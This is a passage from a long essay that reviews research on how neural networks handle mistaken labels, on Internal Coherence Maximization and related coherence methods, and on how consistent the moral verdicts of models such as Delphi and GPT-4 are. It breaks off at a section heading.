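Most neural networks can memorise mistaken verdicts, but the hope that a compact model will overrule them depends on its being unable to do so. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. One of their networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, while its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about what guessing among ten categories would give. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted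 every training example, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks had learned the regularities that remained and memorised the random labels.

A memorised verdict gives no guidance about other cases. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) finds that networks that have perfectly memorised the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen examples. Two networks that had memorised the same scattered errors in moral judgment might likewise judge new cases very differently.

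However, networks usually learn the pattern before they memorise. For *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained 100 networks, each from a different random start, for one pass through the data. With real labels, many examples were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified across the networks, which suggests that the easy ones follow simple patterns that every network learns early. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, could reduce memorisation of noise without harming what the network learned from real data.

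The broader tendency of networks to find simple functions is called simplicity bias. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in 2019 that deep learning generalises because the mapping from a network's parameters to the function it computes is biased towards simple functions. If so, there is some pressure towards coherence even without an added penalty for complexity. But Zhang's networks show that this pressure is too weak to stop a network from storing exceptions if it trains for long enough.

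### How much random error a network can tolerate

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best network trained to recognise handwritten digits classified 91% of new digits correctly, even though its training data had 100 random labels for every reliable one. Frequency matching explains this result. Of 101 labels for a given digit, about 11 are correct (the reliable one and ten random ones that happen to be right), while each of the nine wrong answers gets about ten. The correct label is therefore slightly more common than any wrong one, and a network with enough data can detect the difference.

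Rolnick and colleagues then concentrated the errors on particular wrong labels. The networks still performed well as long as the correct label was the most common by at least a small margin, but their performance dropped when the most common wrong label became about as common as the correct one.

Moral labels often have only two values, so mistakes can't spread over nine wrong answers as they can with digits. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that certain networks approach the best possible classifier, given enough data, if the share of false labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. The limit is 90% for ten digits and 50% for a two-way verdict, and the kidney participants' 10 to 14% is far below both. But the proof covers only symmetric noise, in which a false label is equally likely to be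 any of the wrong ones, so it doesn't cover the errors of a judge who leans against one kind of patient.

### When a network corrects its labels

A network that classifies new cases well may still repeat the false labels it was trained on. In some experiments, though, networks have given correct answers even on training examples with false labels. Doshi, Das and colleagues showed this most clearly in *To grok or not to grok* (2023). The title refers to grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described in small networks that first memorised their examples and much later, often suddenly, began to answer new ones correctly.

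Doshi and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours, so that 60 + 50 = 13. They trained it on half of all possible sums and gave 35% of these a random label. They also varied the weight decay, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero and so plays much the same role as λ, the constant that sets how heavily complexity is penalised.

- With no weight decay, the network learned the rule and memorised the false sums as well. It was nearly perfect on both the training labels and new sums.
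- With moderate weight decay, it memorised only some of the false sums and gave the true answer for the rest.
- With stronger weight decay, it gave the true answer for nearly all of them. Its accuracy on the training labels settled near 65%, because it disagreed with the 35% that were false.
- With stronger weight decay still, it first learned the rule and then lost it, ending with guesses on old and new sums alike.

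Doshi and colleagues also saw how this happened inside the network. Without weight decay, some neurons carried the periodic patterns that compute the sum, and others stored the false labels. When the researchers removed the neurons that stored false labels, accuracy on those labels fell but accuracy on new sums stayed high. Weight decay had a similar effect during training, and nearly all the neurons came to carry the general pattern. Advocates of coherence pressure hope for this behaviour, but it required a suitable penalty and enough data. With too few examples or too many false labels, the network memorised everything and learned no rule.

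More recent work suggests that a network can compute the right answer even while it outputs a memorised false one. For *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained a small language model to add four-digit numbers, with false answers for 5% of the training sums. At first the model answered even these sums correctly, although it had never seen their correct answers. Later it began to reproduce the false labels. At that stage, the researchers could still read the first digit of the correct sum from its intermediate layers about half the time, and the false digit mostly appeared only in the last layer.

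Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found something similar in a network trained on modular addition with 80% false labels. The network's answers to new sums were badly corrupted, but when they kept only the strongest periodic component of each neuron, its answers became nearly perfect. They could do this because mathematicians know what a solution to modular addition looks like inside such a network. A more general method that didn't rely on this knowledge recovered much less. Nobody has a comparable description of correct moral judgment, so the general method's result is probably the better guide for ethics.

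The two experiments gave opposite results about whether a model learns the rule or the false labels first. Du's model learned the rule first, as one would expect from Arpit and colleagues' work, which suggests that stopping training early could filter out errors. Liu and Lu found that their model fitted the false labels first, at least early in training and when every update used the whole dataset. They saw the same order in a network trained on handwritten digits. Whether early stopping helps may therefore depend on the training procedure.

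### When the errors follow a rule

Almost all of the false labels discussed so far were random. A prejudice is different because it recurs in similar cases, so a learner can predict it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds of error. He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a false one. In one version, the false solutions contained random errors. In the other, all the false solutions to a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

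He measured how the model divides its probability between the correct answer and all the false answers that his error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible false answers)

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%, since half of the solutions are correct. The more usual test, which compares the correct answer with one false answer, can be misleading. If a model gives 50% probability to the correct answer and splits the other 50% evenly over ten false ones, the correct answer wins every comparison by 50% to 5%, even though the model is as likely to give a false answer as the correct one.

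When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability on one collection of problems and 59.4% on a second. This is only about nine points above the 50% expected from frequency matching. When the correct answer was compared only with the single false answer in the training data, its share in the same model was 77.6%. In smaller models, the correct answer's share of the total probability was below 50% on the first collection, partly because these models give some probability to answers that never occurred in training. On the second collection, the shift towards the correct answer appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

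The models did not favour the correct answer when the false rule was consistent. They rated the correct answer as more likely in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and the figure came closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. Their preference then depended on how frequent each rule was. His smallest models rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of pairs when the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it produced 80%. The models also showed no preference for the true versions of Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which he had consistently replaced names, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo.

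His most informative experiment varied only how he chose the false answer for each problem. He always measured the model's share against the same set of about 17 possible false answers. In one condition he chose among them at random. In another, the choice depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, so a number ending in 3 might always go with a product that was seven too high. Other conditions used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn, or a calculation on all the numbers, which the models never learned.

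| How the training data chose the false answer | Share of the correct answer, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% |
| From two last digits | 49.2% |
| From one last digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer did better when the model could not predict the error than when it could. The contrast between the random choice and the single digit persisted in models of up to three billion parameters. This doesn't show that the models adopted the false system, because the correct answer still had a 65.1% share against the one false answer that the digit picked out. The low overall share may mean only that the models were less confident of the correct answer. Krestnikov cannot rule this out, partly because the random and learnable versions used different problems.

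The correct answer did win against one false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% in the smallest model, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this result. In a separate test, he linked a false rule to checks in other kinds of problem, and models ranked the correct solution first more often than they did without the checks. That test used only the less reliable comparison with a single false answer. Both results may mean that a false rule does worse when it has to fit with correct reasoning around it, though neither experiment was designed to show this. Such an effect would resemble the way background theories correct a prejudice in wide reflective equilibrium.

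Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of his paper. The first was that models filter a false system more strongly the longer its description is. The evidence for this came from comparing the correct answer with a single false one. For instance, going from one false rule to two raised the correct answer's success in these comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48%. The second claim was that consistent errors make the correct answer do worse than chance, but this result turned out to reflect the shorter length of the false solutions. The third was that the preference for truth appears at every model size, which did not hold when measured by the correct answer's share of the total probability.

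Compression therefore remains his motivation for the experiments, and he does not claim to have measured it as the mechanism. The two-part code explains why a predictable error should take fewer bits to encode than an unpredictable one. The last-digit results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The experiments also come from one author, who worked mostly on one family of mathematical problems and used models far smaller than commercial ones.

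### Slips and prejudices

None of these experiments used moral labels, so we can only infer what they imply for ethics. They suggest that training may filter out scattered mistakes. If a tired doctor occasionally picks the wrong patient and nothing in the records predicts when, a network can fit those decisions only by memorising them individually. With a suitable penalty, it may predict the right choice instead, and so do better than the doctors who supplied its labels. Without the penalty, it may memorise the mistakes, but they should then have little effect on new cases.

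Suppose instead that the exceptions reflect a prejudice with a pattern, and 30 of the hospital's 40 went against a younger patient with a foreign surname. A feature for surnames would take 60 bits to encode and reduce the total from 292 to 191, as waiting times did in the table. The shortest code therefore includes the prejudice in the rule, and a network that learns this rule will apply the prejudice to patients no doctor at the hospital has seen.

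A designer could try to prevent this by leaving surnames out of the inputs. The 30 decisions would then look like noise, unless the patient's address or first language gave the same information. But leaving out a feature can also hide good reasons for a decision, as with the hospital that never recorded waiting times.

In arithmetic, the rule the networks recovered was the true one because the researchers had built the data that way, but in a set of moral verdicts, the most common pattern may be the prejudice. If 960 of the 1,000 decisions had gone against patients with foreign surnames, the 40 fair ones would be the exceptions, and coherence pressure would tend to remove them.

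## Can a model be trained to make its own verdicts coherent?

A model can be trained to make its own verdicts coherent, as long as it already knows a good deal about the subject. Researchers have had language models label thousands of claims so that the labels fit together, and then trained the models on those labels. On mathematics and common misconceptions, this works almost as well as training on correct labels. The method uses no human labels and coherence is its whole objective, whereas in the last section the pressure towards coherence was a side effect of fitting human labels.

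### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been further trained as an assistant. ICM then searches for the labels for a set of unlabelled claims that score best on two measures.

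The first, mutual predictability, is how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The prompt lists the other claims with their labels, then the claim in question, and the model gives a probability for that claim's current label. The measure adds up the logarithms:

P = log p(y₁ | x₁, all other labelled claims) + log p(y₂ | x₂, all other labelled claims) + …

Here x₁ is the first claim and y₁ its label. The second measure, I, counts contradictions between pairs of labels under a few simple rules. For example, two different answers to one sum cannot both be correct, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The overall score is

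U = αP − I

where α sets the balance between the two measures.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's automatic tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

Consistency requires exactly one true claim in each pair, so there are four possible ways to label the two pairs. Two of these favour honesty in one pair and dishonesty in the other, so their labels predict each other badly. The other two follow a clear pattern, with one favouring honesty and correct code and the other reversing every label. The model gives the labelling that favours honesty a higher probability because of what it learned about harm in pretraining, so in this case pretraining determines which way the model's verdicts are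 revised.

Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest U.
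4. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, it still keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks during the search. Accepting some bad changes early on helps it escape from poor labellings.

The third step is necessary because the penalty for contradictions in U is weak. At α = 50, the usual starting value, a contradictory pair lowers U about as much as reducing the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.86. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U without the repair step left many contradictions.

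If mutual predictability were the only goal, the search could label every claim "true". The model could then predict each label from the others with near certainty, but the labels would be worthless. The consistency rules prevent this because they don't allow "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" to both be true. When the researchers removed the rules, the search almost always ended in this trivial solution on comparisons between two responses, but rarely on questions of fact. They therefore credit most of ICM's success to mutual predictability. The rules check only pairs of claims, so they would allow a cycle in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

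ICM has no counterpart to faithfulness, the part of the formal model of reflective equilibrium that ties a person to her initial judgments. Its starting labels are random, and the search can reverse them. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. The pretrained model keeps the search from settling on an arbitrary coherent set of labels.

### Results without human labels

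Wen and colleagues trained models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on correct or human labels. The models judged answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), checked solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), picked the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessed which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
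|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Human | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |

For helpfulness, the answer counted as correct was the majority view of four people, while each human training label came from one person. ICM therefore predicted a group's opinion better than individual annotators did, but that opinion may differ from what is actually helpful.

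ICM's mistakes also seem to differ from random errors. When the researchers replaced its labels with equally accurate labels containing random errors, performance dropped. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, its remaining errors may well be systematic.

The largest test used Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, where many of the researchers work. ICM labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trained an assistant to produce responses that scored well. They trained a second assistant in the same way from Anthropic's human labels. On average the two did equally well, though the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The reward model of another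 Anthropic system, Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants, so the result depends on that model's standards. People also chose the three values in the instruction, and Wen and colleagues say that people would still need to check how a model interprets them.

### When consistency and accuracy come apart

In the gender task, five annotators labelled 100 test pairs and never attributed both posts in a pair to the man. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing and about 80% for ICM. Removing contradictions could not have helped the annotators, since they had none. The model did better because it had learned more about how men and women write.

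Whether a model could outdo people in ethics in the same way depends on what its training text contains. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the task had known answers, and a large body of writing contains plenty of evidence about those answers. The same writing certainly contains evidence of what people think is right, but moral philosophers dispute how much evidence it contains of what *is* right.

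Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and built pairs in which only one poem mentioned it. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model doesn't treat mentioning the sun as a mark of a good poem. ICM could also miss a moral view that rests on an unfamiliar consideration. For example, if few writers have treated waiting time as a reason to favour a patient, a search for coherent labels is unlikely to find that view.

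### Why coherence might lead to truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why methods like ICM work. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over complete sets of answers, which in practice comes from a pretrained model. The coherence of a set of answers, χ, is the logarithm of its joint probability under the prior:

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + … = log₂ p(a₁, a₂, a₃, …)

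In probability theory, the order of the answers makes no difference, though this is only roughly true of real language models. ICM's measure differs slightly because it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

Encoding an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so −χ is the description length of the answers. In the hospital example, the sender had to spell out a rule and its exceptions. Here the sender and the receiver both have the pretrained model, and the sender transmits only the answers. An answer takes few bits if the model expects it, whether because a simple principle implies it or because people often write it, as can happen with a common prejudice.

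Qiu and colleagues connect the most coherent set of answers with a version of reflective equilibrium that treats both principles and verdicts as more or less general beliefs. "Lying is always wrong" and "the neighbour was right to lie" would be two answers in the same set, and a model that assigns them a low joint probability would tend to give up one. The model learns from text which beliefs support each other, whereas someone has to list the arguments for the formal model.

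The most coherent combination of answers may not contain the most popular answer to each question. Qiu and colleagues show this with an example about sauces for burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.30. The four other combinations pair mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries, and each has a probability of 0.175. Taken separately, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 0.35 (tied with "something else"), against 0.30 for mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, with χ = log₂ 0.30 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

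The same numbers could describe verdicts on two lies, one that keeps refugees hidden and one that spares a dying patient distress. Each lie may be forbidden, permitted but not required, or required.

| | Lie to the patient forbidden | Merely permitted | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lie about the refugees forbidden** | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Merely permitted** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Required** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

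For either lie alone, "merely permitted" and "required" each have a probability of 0.35, and "forbidden" has 0.30. The most coherent pair of verdicts is still "forbidden" for both lies. Maximising coherence can therefore favour a principled minority view over the most popular verdict on each case.

In this example, though, the strict view wins only because its opponents are split. If the question is whether each lie is forbidden, the pair "not forbidden, not forbidden" wins with a probability of 0.70. When two cases have only two possible verdicts each, the most coherent pair can never go against the more popular verdict in both cases. The choice of available answers therefore affects which view is most coherent, much as the wording of the sentences affected the formal model.

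### What the theory guarantees

Qiu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on accuracy. It applies to a learner that has N correct labels and chooses the answers that best combine fit to those labels with coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ* + log₂ e

and χ* is the coherence of the true answers. In words, the guarantee is strong if the true answers, taken together, are already probable under the pretrained model, or if there are a great many correct labels.

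Suppose there are 1,000 cases and 500 randomly sampled correct labels, and δ is 0.05. If the model assigns every true answer a probability of 0.999 given the earlier ones, the bound guarantees 81% accuracy. At 0.99 it guarantees 63%. At 0.9 the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing, though the model may still do well in practice.

This theorem doesn't directly cover ICM, which uses no correct labels. Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture, supported by a heuristic argument, about why coherence alone often works. They also warn that a method that maximises a lower bound may not be the best in practice.

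They consider the objection that their method could settle on any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that pretraining makes most of these improbable, and that the truth only has to be more probable than a typical set of answers drawn from the model. If it isn't, they concede, the method may converge on something coherent but false. This reply is plausible for arithmetic, but in ethics it assumes that what people have written already tends towards the moral truth, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

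Their experiments suggest that too much coherence can do harm. A small model that repeatedly revised its answers to mathematics problems improved from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Runs peaked at 45.9% on average, typically around the twentieth round, and then got worse, although picking each run's best round in hindsight exaggerates the peak. In early trials, some runs collapsed into a narrow set of answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the original model's predictions. This works rather like faithfulness, because it keeps later answers close to the original model's.

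In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 scientific and four emotional questions, each time with its other answers in view. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones until the model called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up that shows the effect clearly. Still, the test shows that answers can become more alike in ways unrelated to whether they are correct.

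### What a model may find instead of the truth

A set of labels can be coherent because it tracks the truth or some other pattern in the data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026). They used bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples and then labels them again with its earlier labels in the prompt. This was their closest substitute for ICM, which they didn't run. They also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input.

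The researchers first gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair at random.

- When the prompt reported that a professor agreed with one of the answers, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.
- When one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, most methods stayed within five points of their usual accuracy.
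- When one solution was in the past or future tense, most stayed within two points.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on how prominent the feature is to the model. They found stronger effects with statements by politicians and other public figures. When the task was to judge whether these statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the task was to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity at least as closely as their explicitness.

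Finally, they mixed mathematical claims with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. They wanted confident scores for the mathematics and scores near the middle for the politics. All the methods gave the political claims scores about as confident as those for the mathematics. Someone who thinks some of those political claims are true would not object to confident scores in themselves, but the methods had no evident basis for them.

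Nobody has run the same tests on moral verdicts, so we can only guess what would be most prominent in them. These results make political leaning, harsh language and the approval of an authority strong candidates. Politics is perhaps the most worrying, because labels that follow one party's line predict each other well and rarely contradict each other. A model could excuse every bribe taken by one party's politicians and condemn every bribe taken by the other's without breaking ICM's rules.

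### Checking the labels when the subject is ethics

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral verdicts. On a sample from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgments, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with each of four models. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, another moral test set, accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, rose from 65% to 86%. On the utilitarian part, which asks which of two experiences is more pleasant, it rose only from 52% to 60%.

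Accuracy here means agreement with human labels. The Norm Bank is meant as a record of what participants thought, not as a moral standard, and ETHICS excludes cases on which its raters disagreed. ICM was therefore mostly predicting majority opinion, often on easy cases. If it had corrected a mistake that most raters shared, as advocates of coherence pressure hope it would, the correction would have been scored as an error.

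Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm human rights equally for 213 groups of people. The pretrained models made errors on 12% of the statements and ICM on 4%. For any given right, the correct label is the same for every group, so a method that favours uniform labels has an advantage whether or not it tracks anything moral. The lower error rate therefore may not mean that coherence removed prejudice. Some of the errors may also have been accurate descriptions of how governments treat people, such as denying that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country. All the models made fewer errors when the statement said that people *should* have the right.

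Even without correct labels, researchers could test whether a model's verdicts depend on the wrong feature. They could change the politician's party in each bribery case and see whether the verdict changes. This would expose a partisan pattern, but someone would first have to decide that party is irrelevant, and the test would miss any mistake that affects both versions equally.

A few human labels on the cases where the model is least certain may also help. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), four such labels raised accuracy in predicting Nigerian survey answers by more than 30 percentage points, even though coherence scores fell.

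Researchers would come closest to reflective equilibrium by going back to the people who gave the verdicts. They could show a person each of her verdicts that the model overruled, along with the verdicts it clashed with, and ask whether she now gives it up. They would need a comparison group that answered again without seeing the clashes, because many people change their minds within a week anyway. Even then, a person who agreed might only be deferring to the model, especially since ICM supplies labels without reasons she could examine.

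## Are models trained on moral verdicts more consistent than people?

Nobody has shown that models trained on moral verdicts are more consistent than people. A designer can make a model give the same answer every time it gets an identical question, while most people change some of their answers over a week. But models often change their verdicts when someone rewords the question. One study gave reworded dilemmas to both models and people, and most of the models contradicted themselves because of a bias that the people didn't share. The best evidence on how models handle contradictions comes from smaller, older systems, whose designers could see where the contradictions were.

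### Systems that bring contradictions into view

In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) trained a small neural network on cases in which Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases add a motive (such as self-defence), a consequence (such as saving many innocent lives) or both. The network learned from 59 examples to label cases as permissible or impermissible, and Guarini tested it on 267 more.

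Some of the cases imitate an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argues that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may also end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Many people agree that you may disconnect yourself but deny that the woman may have an abortion, because they think disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to give these two verdicts.

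Guarini then looked at how the network represented the cases internally. It encodes each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space, and he measured each point's distance from the average permissible case and the average impermissible one. In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden imposed on her, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network labelled this impermissible, as it had learned to do, but the point lay closer to the average permissible case. Guarini's explanation is that the network weighs the features twice, and that freedom from the burden outweighs the killing in the internal representation but not in the final output.

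The network's two verdicts don't contradict each other, because killing and allowing to die are different inputs. As in the story of Jan and Marius, the verdicts are incoherent only when combined with the judgment that the cases are morally alike, and the network's outputs don't include that judgment. Guarini suggests that a case on the wrong side of the internal map may show where people are open to changing their minds. That seems plausible, but the case's position isn't evidence that the verdict is wrong, and Guarini accepts that a different measure of distance could give a different result.

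In earlier work, Guarini considered a contrast-case method for deciding which verdicts to reconsider. The method is to find two cases that differ in one feature and have different verdicts, then judge whether that feature justifies the difference. For example, if Jill may let Jack die to escape a burden but may not kill him to escape it, the different verdicts are justified only if killing is worse than letting die. A program can easily find such pairs, but a person has to judge whether the difference is justified.

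She could not do this for all her verdicts at once. With 100 cases, there are about a million comparisons such as "this case is more like that one than like this other one", and checking by brute force whether they could all be true together would take 2^1,000,000 steps. Guarini therefore doubts that telling people one set of verdicts is more coherent overall than another would help them. A specific precedent, with an explanation of why the apparent differences don't matter, would be more useful. He had already made a similar objection to Thagard's account of coherence in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning* (2003), arguing that people cannot work out how coherent their beliefs are overall, so they cannot use the result in an argument.

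GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, has people resolve contradictions as they arise. Ethicists rate how far each possible action satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm and respecting a patient's autonomy, and say which of two actions is better. The program searches for a principle that reproduces all their verdicts. Suppose a patient refuses his medication, and calling a doctor scores two points higher on preventing harm and two points lower on autonomy than leaving him alone. If the ethicists prefer the call in one such case and oppose it in another with the same scores, no principle based on those scores can fit both verdicts. The Andersons treat this as a sign that one verdict is mistaken or that the description lacks a morally relevant feature.

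A network trained on the hospital's records could have memorised or contradicted the ten unusual decisions without anyone noticing that waiting times were missing. But GenEth's approach requires people to score every case by hand, which limits it to small collections of cases, and its principle can be no better than their scores.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach with Delphi and used far more verdicts than anyone could check. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, they started from a language model with 11 billion parameters and trained it on the 1.7 million judgments in the Commonsense Norm Bank. Delphi's verdicts could change with small changes in a case. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

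On new examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the human label 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from the same period. We can infer little about Delphi's consistency from its accuracy. If its errors were scattered at random and each verdict had two possible values, Delphi would give opposite verdicts on two descriptions of the same case about 13% of the time (2 × 0.928 × 0.072). If its errors depended only on the case and not on its wording, it would always give both descriptions the same verdict, with the same overall accuracy.

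Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is inconsistent and biased. Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a more fundamental criticism in a reply published the same year. They argued that the people who supplied the labels disagree, and that merging their judgments does not produce a norm. Delphi's designers answered that moral philosophy also starts from inconsistent intuitions, and that Rawls thought people could still work from them towards principles.

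This answer shows that inconsistent starting points don't rule out the approach, but it doesn't show that Delphi's training works like Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Reflective equilibrium can overturn a widely held view, whereas Delphi's designers trained it only to match people's verdicts. Nothing in that training would lead it to reject a prejudice that most of the labels reflected.

The 2025 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* partly addresses the criticism. It describes Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants, which is a more modest aim than teaching a machine morality. The researchers also tried a hybrid that combines Delphi's learned judgments with explicit constraints. This is closer to reflective equilibrium, although whoever writes the constraints strongly influences how the judgments are revised.

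### What happens when the wording changes

Most language models learn about ethics from general text and their later training as assistants, not from a collection of verdicts like Delphi's. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) tested 11 such models, up to GPT-4, on 10,000 moral questions, each reworded in several ways. For every answer, a language model also wrote the rule of thumb that the answer seemed to follow. The researchers then scored how similar in meaning a model's answers, or its rules, were across the rewordings.

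GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had the highest score, 0.681, and the newer GPT-4's scored 0.641. Two answers that stress different considerations lower the score even if both could be true, so the scores are not percentages of consistent verdicts. They also correlated only moderately (0.56) with people's judgments of whether the answers meant the same thing.

Bonagiri and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it made answers less consistent when they asked the same question five times, but made almost no difference when they asked five rewordings of the question. So the variation between rewordings did not come mainly from chance, and a designer cannot remove it by having the model always choose its most likely answer.

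Adding a human-written rule of thumb to the prompt helped somewhat, raising GPT-3.5's score from 0.438 to 0.548 on 500 selected questions. Consistency had no significant correlation with accuracy on two tests with known answers, one about common misconceptions and one about everyday situations. On the misconceptions test, the most consistent model, Falcon-7B, was right 34% of the time, compared with 57% for the less consistent Mistral-7B.

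Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradiction rates of up to 78%, even when a model stays within one ethical framework. They wrote four scenarios, including a lie to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism (which judges them by their effects on well-being) and virtue ethics (which considers the character of the person acting). Within each framework, they compared a model's three answers to each scenario in pairs. The table gives the number of conflicting pairs out of 12.

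| Framework | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Utilitarianism | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In total, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) conflicted. The 78% figure is for the mother with dementia under deontology, where seven of the nine pairs conflicted. All three models are open and small or mid-sized, and the smallest, Mistral, had the fewest conflicts.

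Even 18% may overestimate how often these models contradict themselves, because the prompts differ in more than style. One describes lying to the mother as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her, and asks the same question. To approve of the lie both times, a model would have to answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. People might also waver if they heard an argument for one side and later an argument for the other.

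Nokhiz and colleagues' method of identifying conflicts is also open to question. They translated the answers into formal logic, using agents based on Google's Gemini models together with human annotators. In the dementia example, Llama described the lie in both answers as something that may be compassionate, but whose correctness depends on further considerations. In the translation, those considerations are motives and consequences for one answer, and a duty to weigh honesty against harm for the other. The researchers conclude that the two "do not completely align", which is a much weaker claim than that they contradict each other. In another example, Llama described funding small library branches as morally justifiable and correct, and the translation turned this into an obligation. That obligation then conflicted with a second answer, in which Llama described favouring the busy branches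 as possibly justifiable too.

Vague answers can also hide inconsistency. A model that always answers "it depends" will rarely contradict itself, but it gives no verdicts to compare with a person's.

### Noise and bias

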